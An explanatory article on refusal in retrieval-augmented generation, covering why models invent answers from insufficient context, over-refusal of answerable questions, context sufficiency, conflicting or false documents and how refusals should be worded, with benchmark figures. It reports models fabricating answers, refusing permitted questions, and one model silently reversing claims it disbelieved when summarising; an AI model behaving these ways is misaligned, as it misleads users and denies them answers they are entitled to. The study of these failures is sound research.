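# Refusal in Retrieval-Augmented Generation When the Retrieved Text Is Insufficient

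## How retrieval-augmented generation works and why it invents answers

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method for answering questions with a language model and a collection of documents. A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. On its own, it answers from what it learned in training. A RAG system first searches the collection for passages related to the question, then puts the closest matches into the model's prompt (the text the model receives before it replies) with an instruction to base the answer on them. The collection can include documents that are private or newer than the model's training data. Its owner can change it without retraining the model, and a reader who doubts an answer can look up the passage behind it.

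Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name and the two parts it still has: a retriever that finds passages, and a generator, a language model that writes the answer from them. When the passages do not contain the answer, many systems produce one anyway, whereas a faithful system, which asserts only what the passages support, would decline to answer.

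### One question, start to finish

Suppose a company has loaded its employee handbook into a RAG system. One passage grants employees four weeks of paid leave a year, but nothing in the handbook covers paid leave for contractors. A contractor asks the system how many weeks of paid leave contractors get.

Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts the handbook into short passages called chunks. Lewis and colleagues cut all of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. The current default in OpenAI's *Vector Stores* is 800 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with 400 tokens of overlap between neighbouring chunks, so a rule split by one cut has a good chance of appearing whole in the next chunk.

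A second model converts every chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Google's *File search*, a current commercial version of the pipeline, converts the question the same way and returns the chunks whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. Lewis and colleagues measured similarity by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products, so a higher total meant a better match.

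The contractor's question is about weeks of paid leave, so the passage on employees' paid leave ranks first. A passage on how contractors send invoices might rank second, and one on public holidays third. The system keeps only the top *k* passages. Lewis and colleagues set *k* to 5 or 10 in training, and OpenAI's *file search* tool passes along up to 20 passages by default. The system puts these passages, called the context, in the prompt with the question. The generator reads the whole prompt and writes a reply one token at a time.

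### A search that never reports a miss

No step in that sequence checks whether the answer is there. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) contrasts embedding-based semantic search with a web cache, which stores copies of web pages. A cache reports a miss when it doesn't have the requested page. Semantic search only ranks the passages in its collection, so it always returns the top k, even when they are irrelevant and the answer isn't in the collection.

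One fix is to require a minimum score. OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide describes such a threshold, adjustable between 0 and 1, and warns that a high setting may exclude useful chunks. The file search tool's default minimum is 0, so nothing is excluded. A higher setting would do little for the contractor, because the passage on employees' leave closely matches the subject of the question. It discusses weeks of paid leave and comes from the right company's handbook. A threshold strict enough to remove it would probably also remove it when an employee asks the same question and needs it.

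The score measures relevance, and a relevant passage can still lack the fact needed to answer the question. In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, an account of research at Google, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) give the example of a question about which famous laboratory contained the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its code. A passage explaining that a 404 error means the server cannot find a page, perhaps because of a mistyped address, is relevant but doesn't help answer the question. They call context sufficient when it contains enough information for a definite answer. The contractor's context is relevant but insufficient, and the retriever returns it just as it would return sufficient context.

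### What the generator does with a near miss

So the generator has to detect that the retrieved text doesn't answer the question. A correct reply to the contractor would be something like: "The handbook gives employees four weeks of paid leave. I found nothing in it about paid leave for contractors, so I can't tell you how many weeks you get."

A bad reply would be "Contractors receive two weeks of paid leave per year." No passage contains that number. It comes from parametric knowledge, which is what the model learned in training and can recall without the passages (parameters are the numbers in the model that training adjusts). Training text includes many employment policies, and figures like two weeks appear in them. The model might also reply "four weeks", taking the employees' figure from the top passage. Either reply is a hallucination, an assertion that the permitted sources do not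 support. The two-week reply would still be a hallucination if the company did give contractors two weeks, because the contractor could not tell a correct guess from a wrong one. Many studies use the word more narrowly, for wrong answers only.

A system can also make the opposite mistake, over-refusal, which is easy to overlook. It declines a question that its sources answer. For example, an employee asks how many weeks of leave employees get, and the system replies that it could not find the information, even though the right passage is at the top of the context. A system that refused every question would never invent an answer, but nobody would keep using it. Any claim that a system has stopped hallucinating therefore needs to include a figure for how many answerable questions it now refuses.

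Researchers did not always regard answering without evidence as a fault. Lewis and colleagues listed it among the advantages of their design. On Natural Questions, a standard question-answering test, their system gave the right answer 11.8% of the time when no retrieved document contained it. A system that could only copy answers from the documents would have scored zero on those questions. But their system failed to give the expected answer in about 88% of those cases, and a user who saw only the replies could not have told which ones were right.

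Chatbots also refuse for safety reasons, as when they decline to explain how to make a poison. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention (the usual academic word for refusing to answer), groups the reasons for abstaining by whether they lie in the question and its context, the model's own knowledge, or human values. Safety refusals belong with human values, whereas the contractor's case is a refusal for lack of evidence. One way to tell the two apart is to consider whether adding text to the collection would change the response. If the company adds a rule on contractors' leave to the handbook, the evidence refusal should disappear, but adding a better chemistry textbook should make no difference to the safety refusal. From here on, "refusal" on its own means the evidence kind.

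### Why a model guesses

Language models often invent an answer, though nothing obvious stops them from writing "I don't know". The best-known explanation is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which defines a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, so a correct guess does not count. In the paper's opening example, Kalai and colleagues asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

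Kalai and colleagues' explanation has two stages, the first of which is pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. The researchers prove that a model fitted closely to its training text will make errors on such facts even if the text is free of error. Their proof uses the model as a classifier that sorts valid statements from invalid ones, and shows that the model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate at sorting. The model sorts poorly when there is no pattern to learn, so it also makes errors when it generates text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

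Later training is supposed to correct this, and the second stage of the argument explains why it does so only partly. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing is the better strategy however small p is. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, gives the example of guessing someone's birthday, which has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point. If two models have identical knowledge, the one that always guesses ranks above the one that admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine grade answers simply as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know"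 may still score below a fair answer with factual errors. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by these scores, so they tend to keep the versions that guess.

An experiment in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) bears on how much of this is about knowledge and how much is about willingness to guess. The researchers ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that come without any passages. They then repeated the test, adding to each question a statement that only correct answers would earn credit and an instruction to make a best guess.

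| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When given only the question, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it also gives wrong answers more than three times as often. Telling GPT-5-mini to guess raised its accuracy by about 6 points, enough to put it ahead, but raised its error rate by 56 points. The two models seem to know about the same amount, but they differ in what they do when they don't know the answer. GPT-5-mini is more cautious, though a single line of instruction can override that caution.

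The experiment does not show why o4-mini tends to guess. Scoreboards are a plausible cause, but that is an inference from incentives. The same incentive applies to RAG because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever a search fails to turn up a confident answer.

Grading cannot fully explain why RAG systems invent answers, however, because models sometimes guess more when they have passages than when they have none. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, a family of open models from Google, gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and to 66.1% with insufficient context. The training was the same in both cases. They suggest that extra context raises the model's confidence. The handbook example shows how that could happen. With no context, a model asked about an unknown company's contractors has little reason to prefer one number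 to another, but an official-looking page on paid leave that contains the word "four" gives it a candidate answer.

### The first tests of refusal

Before RAG existed, researchers had already seen systems mistake related text for an answer. In the reading-comprehension tests of the 2010s, a system received a paragraph and a question and had to mark the answer in the text. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) guaranteed that the answer was there, so a system could do well by picking the phrase that looked most closely related to the question. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which adds 53,775 questions that the paragraph cannot answer. Paid workers wrote these questions to look answerable and made sure each paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer of the right type. One question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty on whale hunting.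 The paragraph mentions the treaty without naming it, then names the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940.

The best system tested scored 66.3 on F1, which measures word overlap with the accepted answer and gives full marks for a correct refusal. People scored 89.5, and a program that refused every question would have scored 48.9. About half of the systems' wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the plausible but incorrect answer in the passage.

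Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied the idea to RAG and called it "negative rejection". Their benchmark, RGB, takes its questions from recent news so that models are unlikely to have learned the answers in training. To test negative rejection, they gave each model five web passages per question, all on the topic but none containing the answer, and told it to reply with a set sentence if the information was insufficient. The best of the six models refused 45% of the time in English and 43.33% in Chinese, even when a second model also counted refusals that were worded differently. One question asked which country won the most medals at the 2022 Winter Olympics, which was Norway. One model answered Germany with 31, a total from the 2018 Games.

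Those models date from 2023, and Kalai and colleagues (2026) note that hallucination rates in general have fallen substantially since the early models. But smaller and older models still do badly on this task. *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026) repeats the rejection test with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 in five configurations, and the highest refusal rates were 42.66% and 33%.

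Chen, Hua and Xiao measured how often models answer when they should refuse and how often they refuse when they could answer. They gave twelve open models, from very small to mid-sized, 300 questions with sufficient passages and 300 with insufficient ones, and told them to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions they should have refused. SmolLM2-135M, the smallest model, almost never refused anything and had the highest rate. Phi-4 had the lowest, but it also refused 18.3% of the questions it could have answered from the passages.

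## Deciding when the system should refuse

A response is faithful when the context supports everything it asserts. By that definition, "I can't answer that" is faithful to any context, because it makes no claim about the subject of the question. A system that gave this reply to every question would get a perfect faithfulness score.

Some automatic graders would pass a bare refusal. The grading prompt in *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), a study of safety and hallucination detection, fails an answer only if it adds information beyond the context or contradicts it, and a bare refusal does neither.

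### How a refusal can be unfaithful

Most refusals give a reason, such as "The documents don't say how many weeks of leave you get," which anyone can check by reading the documents. If the top of the context says that employees get four weeks and nothing in it covers contractors, this reason is true for a contractor but false for an employee. Over-refusing the employee's question therefore misreports the context, as inventing a number would.

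In *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG*, Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) count excessive refusal as one of five kinds of hallucination, alongside answering a question that deserved a refusal. They also describe a refusal as a response that contains no claims. These two positions are consistent only if a refusal implies that the documents lack the answer, which is how readers interpret it. An employee who asks about leave and gets only "I can't answer that" will probably conclude that the handbook has no rule on it.

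So faithfulness needs a second condition, that the system should refuse only when the permitted sources do not support an answer. *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (2023) already treated abstention as part of faithfulness, along with following the context when it conflicts with what the model learned in training.

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests this condition with a benchmark, PFaithBench, that gives a model each question twice, once with a context that supports the answer and once with a nearly identical context in which the researchers have removed, replaced or blurred the key fact. The model has to answer with the first context and decline with the second, so a system that always answers or always refuses gets no pair right.

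In a test of 39 open models, each was told to use only the context and to reply "I don't know" when it was insufficient. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct declined 87.8% of the questions with insufficient context, the highest rate of any model, but it also refused 48.4% of the questions with sufficient context. Across pairs of one case with sufficient context and one without, it made the right choice both times in only 41.7%. Qwen3.5-9B with its reasoning mode on did best on this measure, at 74.7%. Olmo's caution is unusual, since 35 of the 39 models erred much more often by answering with insufficient context than by refusing with sufficient context.

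### What counts as sufficient context

Applying the second condition means deciding whether a given context supports an answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) formally defines this, as part of the Google work that Rashtchian and Juan described. A context C is sufficient for a question Q if and only if some answer A′ is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C. "Plausible" means that A′ could be an answer to that question, so a question about someone's birthplace needs a location.

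Under this definition, context can be sufficient even when no single sentence contains the answer. Researchers call a question multi-hop when answering it requires combining several facts. Suppose the question is where Bob was born, and the context includes only the fact that his mother was born in New York. That is insufficient, because people are often born somewhere other than their mother's birthplace. The context becomes sufficient if it also includes the facts that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Similarly, if a line elsewhere in the text retrieved from the handbook gave contractors "the same paid leave as employees", the contractor's question would be answerable and refusing would be a mistake.

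Joren and colleagues also discuss an ambiguous question about what sport Mia plays, where the context describes a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. They count this context as sufficient because it distinguishes the two people and gives an answer for each. By contrast, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) expect a refusal in a *RefusalBench* example that asks when "the company" took control of India. The passage mentions both the East India Company and the Dutch East India Company but gives a specific year for only one of them, so a system cannot answer both readings of the question.

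The context can also be ambiguous. If it contains only the sentence "Ali lives in Paris", it is insufficient for answering which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient by showing that he lives in the French Paris.

That last step depends on knowing that Marseille is in France and that no train runs there from Texas, and neither fact is in the context. So even a judgement about "the context alone" uses some outside knowledge. Joren and colleagues call a context insufficient if the question needs specialised knowledge that the context lacks. They don't say exactly where common knowledge ends and specialised knowledge begins, so two careful people could label the same context differently.

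Sufficiency is easy to confuse with entailment, an older idea in language research. An entailment check decides whether a context establishes a proposed answer to a question, while a sufficiency check needs no proposed answer and decides only whether the context establishes one. A context that entails the proposed answer is sufficient, but a sufficient context may support a different answer. This can happen when two people share a name and the context describes one of them while the answer key describes the other.

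The difference matters in practice because a live system has no reference answers. It also shows up in measurements. Joren and colleagues labelled 115 question-and-context pairs by hand, then gave them to an entailment model along with the reference answers. Of the contexts the model accepted, 93.8% were sufficient, but it accepted only 72.6% of the sufficient ones.

A context can be sufficient even if it contains a wrong answer, because judging sufficiency doesn't involve checking the answer against the truth. If a typo in the handbook gives employees forty weeks of leave, the context still supports a definite, though wrong, answer to the employee's question. Joren and colleagues accept this deliberately, because leaving out the truth check lets a system judge sufficiency while it is running and protects research results from mistakes in benchmark answer keys.

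One objection to the second condition is that a model can have sufficient context and still be likely to get the answer wrong. Joren and colleagues found such failures when a model had to combine facts from several places or do arithmetic. An operator might reasonably prefer a refusal in these cases. Wen and colleagues' framework allows this because it scores the question's answerability separately from the model's confidence in its response, with a full refusal if either score is zero. But the refusal has to give the true reason, such as "I found the figures but couldn't work out the total." It would be false to claim in that case that "the handbook doesn't say."

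### Context only, or context plus memory

Sometimes the context is insufficient but the model learned the answer in training. The operator decides whether the system should answer in that case, and can choose between two rules.

Under the context-only rule, the system refuses whenever the context is insufficient, even if the model could answer without it. Muhamed and colleagues build their tests on this rule, as do Song and colleagues. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) also uses it, with a prompt instructing models to answer "using only the information provided in the context".

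The rule works best where a reader must be able to trace every statement to a document. A lawyer who asks what notice period a contract requires needs the period in that contract, and a typical period from other contracts could do real damage. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of frontier models, includes parts of FaithEval among its tests for this reason, and notes that lawyers also have to hold back when case materials are incomplete. The model's memory can also be out of date, and a reader cannot tell from the reply when the model learned something.

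Under the context-plus-memory rule, the system refuses only when the context and the model's parametric knowledge together are not enough to support an answer. Joren and colleagues describe this as the ideal outcome. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) applies the rule to questions about the video game Minecraft. In its opening example, a player asks whether copper horse armor would let a horse survive three arrows. The answer depends on the arrow's damage, the horse's health and the armor's protection. If the search finds the armor's protection value and the model can reliably supply the other two facts, refusing would serve no purpose. Song and colleagues, who chose the context-only rule, concede in a footnote that in many applications the model is expected to use its parametric knowledge.

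The two rules differ in only one situation, and *Divide-Then-Align* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for how often it comes up. Sun and colleagues sorted questions from public datasets by whether the retrieved passages contained the correct answer and whether the model could answer without any passages. The last two columns of the table are shares calculated from their counts for Llama 2 13B, an open model from 2023. The shares are approximate because requiring passages to contain the *correct* answer is stricter than Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficiency.

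| Context | Model knows the answer | Context-only rule | Context-plus-memory rule | Share of TriviaQA | Share of Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Yes | Answer | Answer | 33.0% | 12.5% |
| Sufficient | No | Answer | Answer | 25.3% | 52.1% |
| Insufficient | Yes | Refuse | Answer | 17.8% | 2.9% |
| Insufficient | No | Refuse | Refuse | 23.9% | 32.5% |

On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the context-only rule would make the system refuse nearly 18% of the questions even though the model could have answered them from memory. On Natural Questions the figure is about 3%. A newer model has probably memorised more public facts, so the rule would make it refuse more questions like these that it could answer. On the company handbook, the rule would lose almost no correct answers, because no model learned the company's leave policy in training.

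The context-plus-memory rule is harder to apply in a live system than in the experiment, a drawback the table does not show. Sun and colleagues had the correct answers, so they could test what the model knew. They asked it each question several times without passages and counted the answer as known if enough of the replies were correct. A live system has no answers to check against, so it must estimate whether the model knows. If it wrongly estimates that the model does, the rule allows the model to guess.

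Sun and colleagues try to discourage lucky guesses. When neither the passages nor the model's memory holds the answer, their training data ranks "I don't know" above every answer, including the correct one. Thakur and colleagues address uncertainty about what a model remembers by asking about game features that the Minecraft wiki documented only after their collection's cut-off date. If a feature also postdates the model's training, neither the passages nor the model's memory can contain the answer, so the system should refuse whether or not it is allowed to answer from memory.

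Telling models to use only the context can also make them too cautious. When Thakur and colleagues tried RefusalBench's context-only prompt on their own questions, models declined many they could have answered. In Muhamed and colleagues' own tests, some models refused more than 60% of the answerable questions.

A published rate of missed refusals is hard to interpret without knowing which rule the researchers applied. When the context is insufficient, a correct answer from memory counts as a success under the context-plus-memory rule and an error under the context-only rule. Zhang and colleagues use the term "internal knowledge leakage" for answering from memory in this way. All 39 of their models did it to some degree, and within most model families the larger ones did it more. It was also common in the models that Joren and colleagues tested, which correctly answered 35–62% of questions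 with insufficient context.

### When documents disagree or are wrong

A response is faithful if it matches its context and factual if it matches the world. When the documents are accurate, a faithful answer is also factual. When the handbook mistypes "four weeks" as "forty weeks", the answer "forty weeks" is faithful but false, while the correct answer, "four weeks", has no support in the context.

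Ming and colleagues designed FaithEval to test models on contexts that are incomplete, contradictory or false. It has about 4,900 questions in three tasks:

- In 2,400 questions, a language model has edited the context to remove the evidence for the answer. The correct response is "unknown".
- In 1,500 questions, two documents support different answers, and the correct response is "conflict". In one case the documents disagree about the name of the tiger in the novel *Life of Pi*.
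- In 1,000 school science questions, the context argues at length for a false answer. The correct response is that false answer.

The researchers tested 18 models released up to September 2024. Every model scored between 13.6 and 68.4 percentage points lower with the evidence removed than with the original contexts. Microsoft's Phi-3-medium fell from 75.8% to 7.4%. Asking models to explain their reasoning step by step helped, but the best score on this task was only 71.8%.

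A system should refuse to choose between contradictory documents, since Joren and colleagues class a contradictory context as insufficient. If one document puts a company's revenue at $10 million and another at $12 million, the system can cite a source for either figure, but a reader who is given only one won't learn about the other. In FaithEval, models from OpenAI's GPT-4 series detected such conflicts 89.35% of the time on average, compared with 5.8% for the Phi-3 models.

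The instruction to watch for conflicts lowered accuracy on questions with ordinary, consistent contexts. When Ming and colleagues added it to such questions, average accuracy fell from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o. The losses are modest, but in a collection where contradictions are rare, most users would see lower accuracy and no benefit.

The task with false contexts is harder to interpret. In one example from the 2025 version of *FaithEval*, the question is why a tree branch floats on water, and the passage provided claims that wood is magnetic. The benchmark counts "wood is magnetic" as correct and "wood is buoyant" as an error. Without context, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly, but with the false contexts it gave the expected answer only 47.5% of the time. People reached 95% on a sample, so the expected answer was easy to find.

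Whether GPT-4o's 47.5% is a bad result depends on the application. A science tutor should say that wood is buoyant. A system that reports the terms of a contract should report them even when they are unusual, and a model that replaced them with more typical ones would be dangerous. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) also argue, in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?*, that improving a model's factuality can make it less faithful to its context.

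The models tested in FaithEval are now old, but newer ones show the same drop. PFaithBench includes 791 questions with both an accurate context and a false one. Gemma 4 31B, a recent open model from Google, gave the context's answer 85.5% of the time when the context was accurate and 42.1% when it was false. Its refusal rate rose only from 8.9% to 13.3%, so most of the additional failures were answers that the context did not support. None of the 39 models gave the context's answer to more than 54.2% of the questions with false contexts.

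*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem in summaries, where the task is to report what a document says. The study used 940 pairs of documents written in the style of official research findings. The two documents in a pair differ only in whether the central claim agrees with what models believe. All the models tested were less faithful when summarizing claims they disbelieved, by 3.8 to 32.3 points, and the gap tended to be larger in stronger models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap and summarized 66.7% of the disbelieved documents faithfully. The gap was small on documents about political or moral questions, where models have no firm belief.

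The models also failed in different ways. When documents made false or biased claims about health, science and social groups, Claude Sonnet declined to summarise 46.6% of them. Those look more like safety refusals than refusals for lack of evidence, since the model had the text it was asked to summarise. One version of Tulu 3 70B, an open model, reversed the claim without telling the reader in 46.9% of its summaries. This is worse for the user than a refusal, because the user at least knows when a system has declined.

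Disbelief doesn't always have such a large effect. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) had models turn structured facts into sentences, using true, fictional and false versions of 912 items. False input lowered faithfulness by only 0.049 points on a five-point scale. The effect was probably small because the models only had to put a given fact into words, whereas they can answer a question from memory.

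Neither rule requires the system to refuse when a document is wrong. Under the context-only rule, the false context is sufficient, so the system should repeat its claim. Under the context-plus-memory rule, two permitted sources conflict, and the operator has to decide how the system should respond. Zahraei and colleagues accept a response as faithful if it reports the claim as written and adds a separate, explicit disclaimer, which also protects the reader. For example, the system could tell the employee, "The handbook gives employees forty weeks of paid leave a year. That is unusually long and may be an error, so check with HR."

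## Deciding what a refusal should say

When a system can't fully answer a question, "I don't know" is honest, but another reply is often more useful. The documents may contain part of the answer, the user may have the missing fact, or another document may answer the question. The table gives a suitable reply for four common situations, with invented examples based on the employee handbook.

| What the search found | Suitable reply | Example |
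|---|---|---|
| Support for one part of the question | Answer that part and name the gap | "Employees get four weeks of paid leave. I found nothing on paid leave for contractors." |
| Documents that disagree | Report both and their sources | "The handbook gives employees four weeks, but the leave policy on the intranet gives five." |
| A rule that depends on a fact about the user | Ask for the fact | "Leave depends on length of service. When did you join?" |
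| Related text without the answer | Refuse and say what would settle it | "I found nothing on contractors' leave. Your contract should cover it." |

*Never the Number* (2026), a paper on systems whose users take the output as fact, calls refusal handling the weakest part of most implementations. It requires a refusal to tell the user what the system *can* do. The system might list the nearest requests it can answer, hand the user over to a person, or let a language model attempt an answer, clearly marked as a different kind of answer.

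### Answering the part the documents cover

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) opens with a student who asks an admissions assistant whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English test score the course requires, and whether the student's grade average is high enough. The assistant's reference material covers only the first two questions. A good reply answers those and says plainly that it can't answer the third.

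A reply that makes up a grade requirement is poor. According to the paper, a reply that answers the covered parts correctly but adds a detail missing from the material is worse, because the reader can't tell which sentence came from the source. In the paper's pilot evaluation, this was the main failure that remained after models were instructed to stay within the material. Naming the gap is therefore not enough, because the covered parts of the reply can still contain invented details.

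Partial answers work best when the parts are independent. If the student asks only "Do I qualify?", meeting two of the three requirements is not enough to support a yes. The system can report what it found on each requirement, but it has to leave the overall question open.

When retrieved documents conflict, the system can also report what each one says. *SURE-RAG* (2026), which checks whether passages justify an answer, withholds the answer when a conflict between them is unresolved. But if the system says only that it can't answer, a user who may know which document is current won't see the conflicting figures. Wen and colleagues count giving several perspectives without preferring one as a form of abstention, and in this case it is usually more helpful than refusing without explanation.

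### Asking the user or refusing

In *PassiveQA*, Baidya (2026) describes a legal assistant that is asked, "Am I entitled to redundancy pay?" It finds the right clause and replies that yes, employees are entitled to it after two years of continuous service. But the user has worked for their employer for only fourteen months. The reply states the law correctly but misleads the user, because the assistant never asked how long they had been employed.

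Under Baidya's rule, the system answers when it has everything it needs, asks when the user could supply what is missing, and abstains when no reply from the user would help. It should abstain on the contractor's question about leave, since the contractor is asking because they don't know the leave rule. Asking adds a turn for the user, so when only one fact is missing, a conditional answer may be better, such as "You qualify if you have at least two years of continuous service."

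One of Baidya's systems also asks the user a question when the retrieved passages conflict. That helps if the user can resolve the conflict, for example by saying which office they work in, but someone who wants to know a company's revenue can't say which of two figures is right. The system tests for conflict by measuring how much the passages' embeddings differ, which is a weak test. If one passage gives employees four weeks of leave and another gives five, their embeddings would probably be very similar despite the contradiction.

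Choosing whether to answer, ask or abstain is difficult for models. Baidya first tested three RAG systems without training the model to make this choice. On 900 questions, divided equally among the three actions, the systems chose correctly 34%, 34% and 38% of the time, while random choice would score about 33%. Baidya then trained the model, Mistral 7B, on 9,000 examples to choose an action before any reply was written. Its average F1 score across the three actions was 55.6%, compared with 35.3% for the best of the earlier systems. F1 combines how many of the cases that need an action the model catches with how often it is right when it picks that action. The trained model scored 71.2% on answering and 63.4% on abstaining, but only 32.6% on asking.

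The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two figures come from different test sets. The trained model also received a list of missing facts with each question, and that list was always empty when the correct action was to answer. A live system would have to identify the missing facts without this list.

### Naming the right gap

A refusal is more useful when it identifies what is missing, but it can identify the wrong thing. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a mathematics problem that defines *x* and asks for *x*² + *y* without defining *y*. A refusal that asks for the value of *y* tells the user how to fix the problem, but one that asks for some other detail leads the user to look for information that won't help.

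Liang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, to refuse and explain. It first learned to imitate about 4,600 worked examples, including refusals that named the missing information. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several replies to each question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the scores were:

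- On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earned 0.3, and a correct explanation of what was missing earned another 0.7. An attempted answer earned nothing.
- On an answerable question, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0, and a refusal −1.

The researchers used a second model to check whether each explanation matched a reference explanation. They also trained versions with parts of the method removed to see what each part contributed.

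| Version | Refused unanswerable questions | Refused and named the right gap | Refused answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.4% | 0.6% | 18.8% |
| Worked examples only | 51.9% | 37.0% | 17.3% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 65.1% | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| Both, no reward for explanations | 64.5% | 50.2% | 17.2% |
| Both, no penalty for refusing answerable questions | 82.4% | 63.8% | 36.2% |
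| Full method (Abstain-R1) | 68.1% | 55.1% | 20.4% |

Refusing and explaining a refusal are separate skills. With reinforcement learning alone, the model refused nearly as often as the full version but rarely identified what information was missing. Most of the ability to explain came from combining worked examples with reinforcement learning, and the reward for explanations added only about five percentage points. The penalty for refusing answerable questions had more effect on over-refusal, which rose from 20.4% to 36.2% without it. But the penalty also makes a wrong answer score better than a refusal on any answerable question, which encourages the model to guess when it can't solve the problem.

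Abstain-R1 was trained without retrieval, and in problems like the one about *y* the gap is visible in the question itself. Thakur and colleagues later tried the model in a RAG system, where it declined 87.7% of unanswerable questions but attempted only 73.1% of answerable ones. They scored whether it declined, not whether it correctly identified what was missing, so the test doesn't show how well its explanations carry over to RAG.

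### Denying that the thing exists

A RAG system can also give a false reason for having no answer. In one question from DeclineCraft, Thakur and colleagues' Minecraft test, a player asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the game's wiki first documented the item in July 2025, after the cut-off date of the collection the system searches. The retrieved pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor.

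Gemma 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer and that answering would require knowing whether copper horse armor exists. This was the only correct response of the three, because it acknowledged the missing knowledge. Qwen3 32B, with its reasoning mode on, replied that copper horse armor is "not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore provide 0 points, then gave the figure for golden horse armor, which is 7. Llama 3.3 70B invented a figure of 8 points when answering without retrieval, but correctly declined when it had the retrieved pages.

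Qwen's reply is a premise denial, an unsupported claim that the thing the user asked about does not exist. The model has no way to verify this claim, though the reply can look like a careful refusal because it rejects the question instead of guessing. Thakur and colleagues count such a claim as an error even if it is true. Premise denials made up 32.4% of replies to their unanswerable questions without retrieval and 13.8% after a single search.

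A model that denies a question's premise because the retrieved passages don't mention an item may be wrong for two reasons. The retriever may have missed passages that do mention it, and the collection itself may be incomplete or out of date. "I found nothing about copper horse armor" is therefore safer than "the wiki doesn't mention it", and both are safer than "it doesn't exist".

Sometimes the documents do justify a denial. Muhamed and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a company's Mars division failed, when the search results state that the company has no such division. The system should tell the user this. However, their category for false premises also includes premises that the results merely fail to support, which would cover the copper armor. *SURE-RAG* separates these cases when it checks a drafted answer. It treats the answer as refuted only if the evidence contradicts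 a central claim, and treats evidence that merely fails to support the answer as insufficient. A list can also justify a denial if it is current and explicitly complete, as when a handbook says "these are the only types of leave we offer".

A person may notice a mistaken denial because the player may have the copper armor on screen, or the employee asking about a new type of leave may have just read the announcement. Thakur and colleagues warn that an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, may not detect that a denial is unsupported. Suppose an agent handling leave requests queries the system about "caregiver leave" and receives the reply "The company has no caregiver leave." If the agent has no other source, it may reject the request and record the reason as fact. The reply "I found no rule on caregiver leave" would give it a reason to pass the request to a person.

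Software can handle a refusal more reliably if it is a fixed code rather than a sentence. *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026) describes a system that fills in forms from a student's uploaded documents. One form question is whether the student has ever been convicted of a felony. If the documents don't cover this, answering "no" would be a guess. The model instead returns a code meaning "insufficient context", and the software asks the student to answer. In automated testing, the system flagged roughly 15–20% of form questions this way.

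### Declining and then guessing

Some replies decline to answer a question and then answer it anyway. Wen and colleagues call this partial abstention and give the example "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." The user gets a guess after a warning that is easy to skip. A useful partial answer instead declines one part of the question and answers another.

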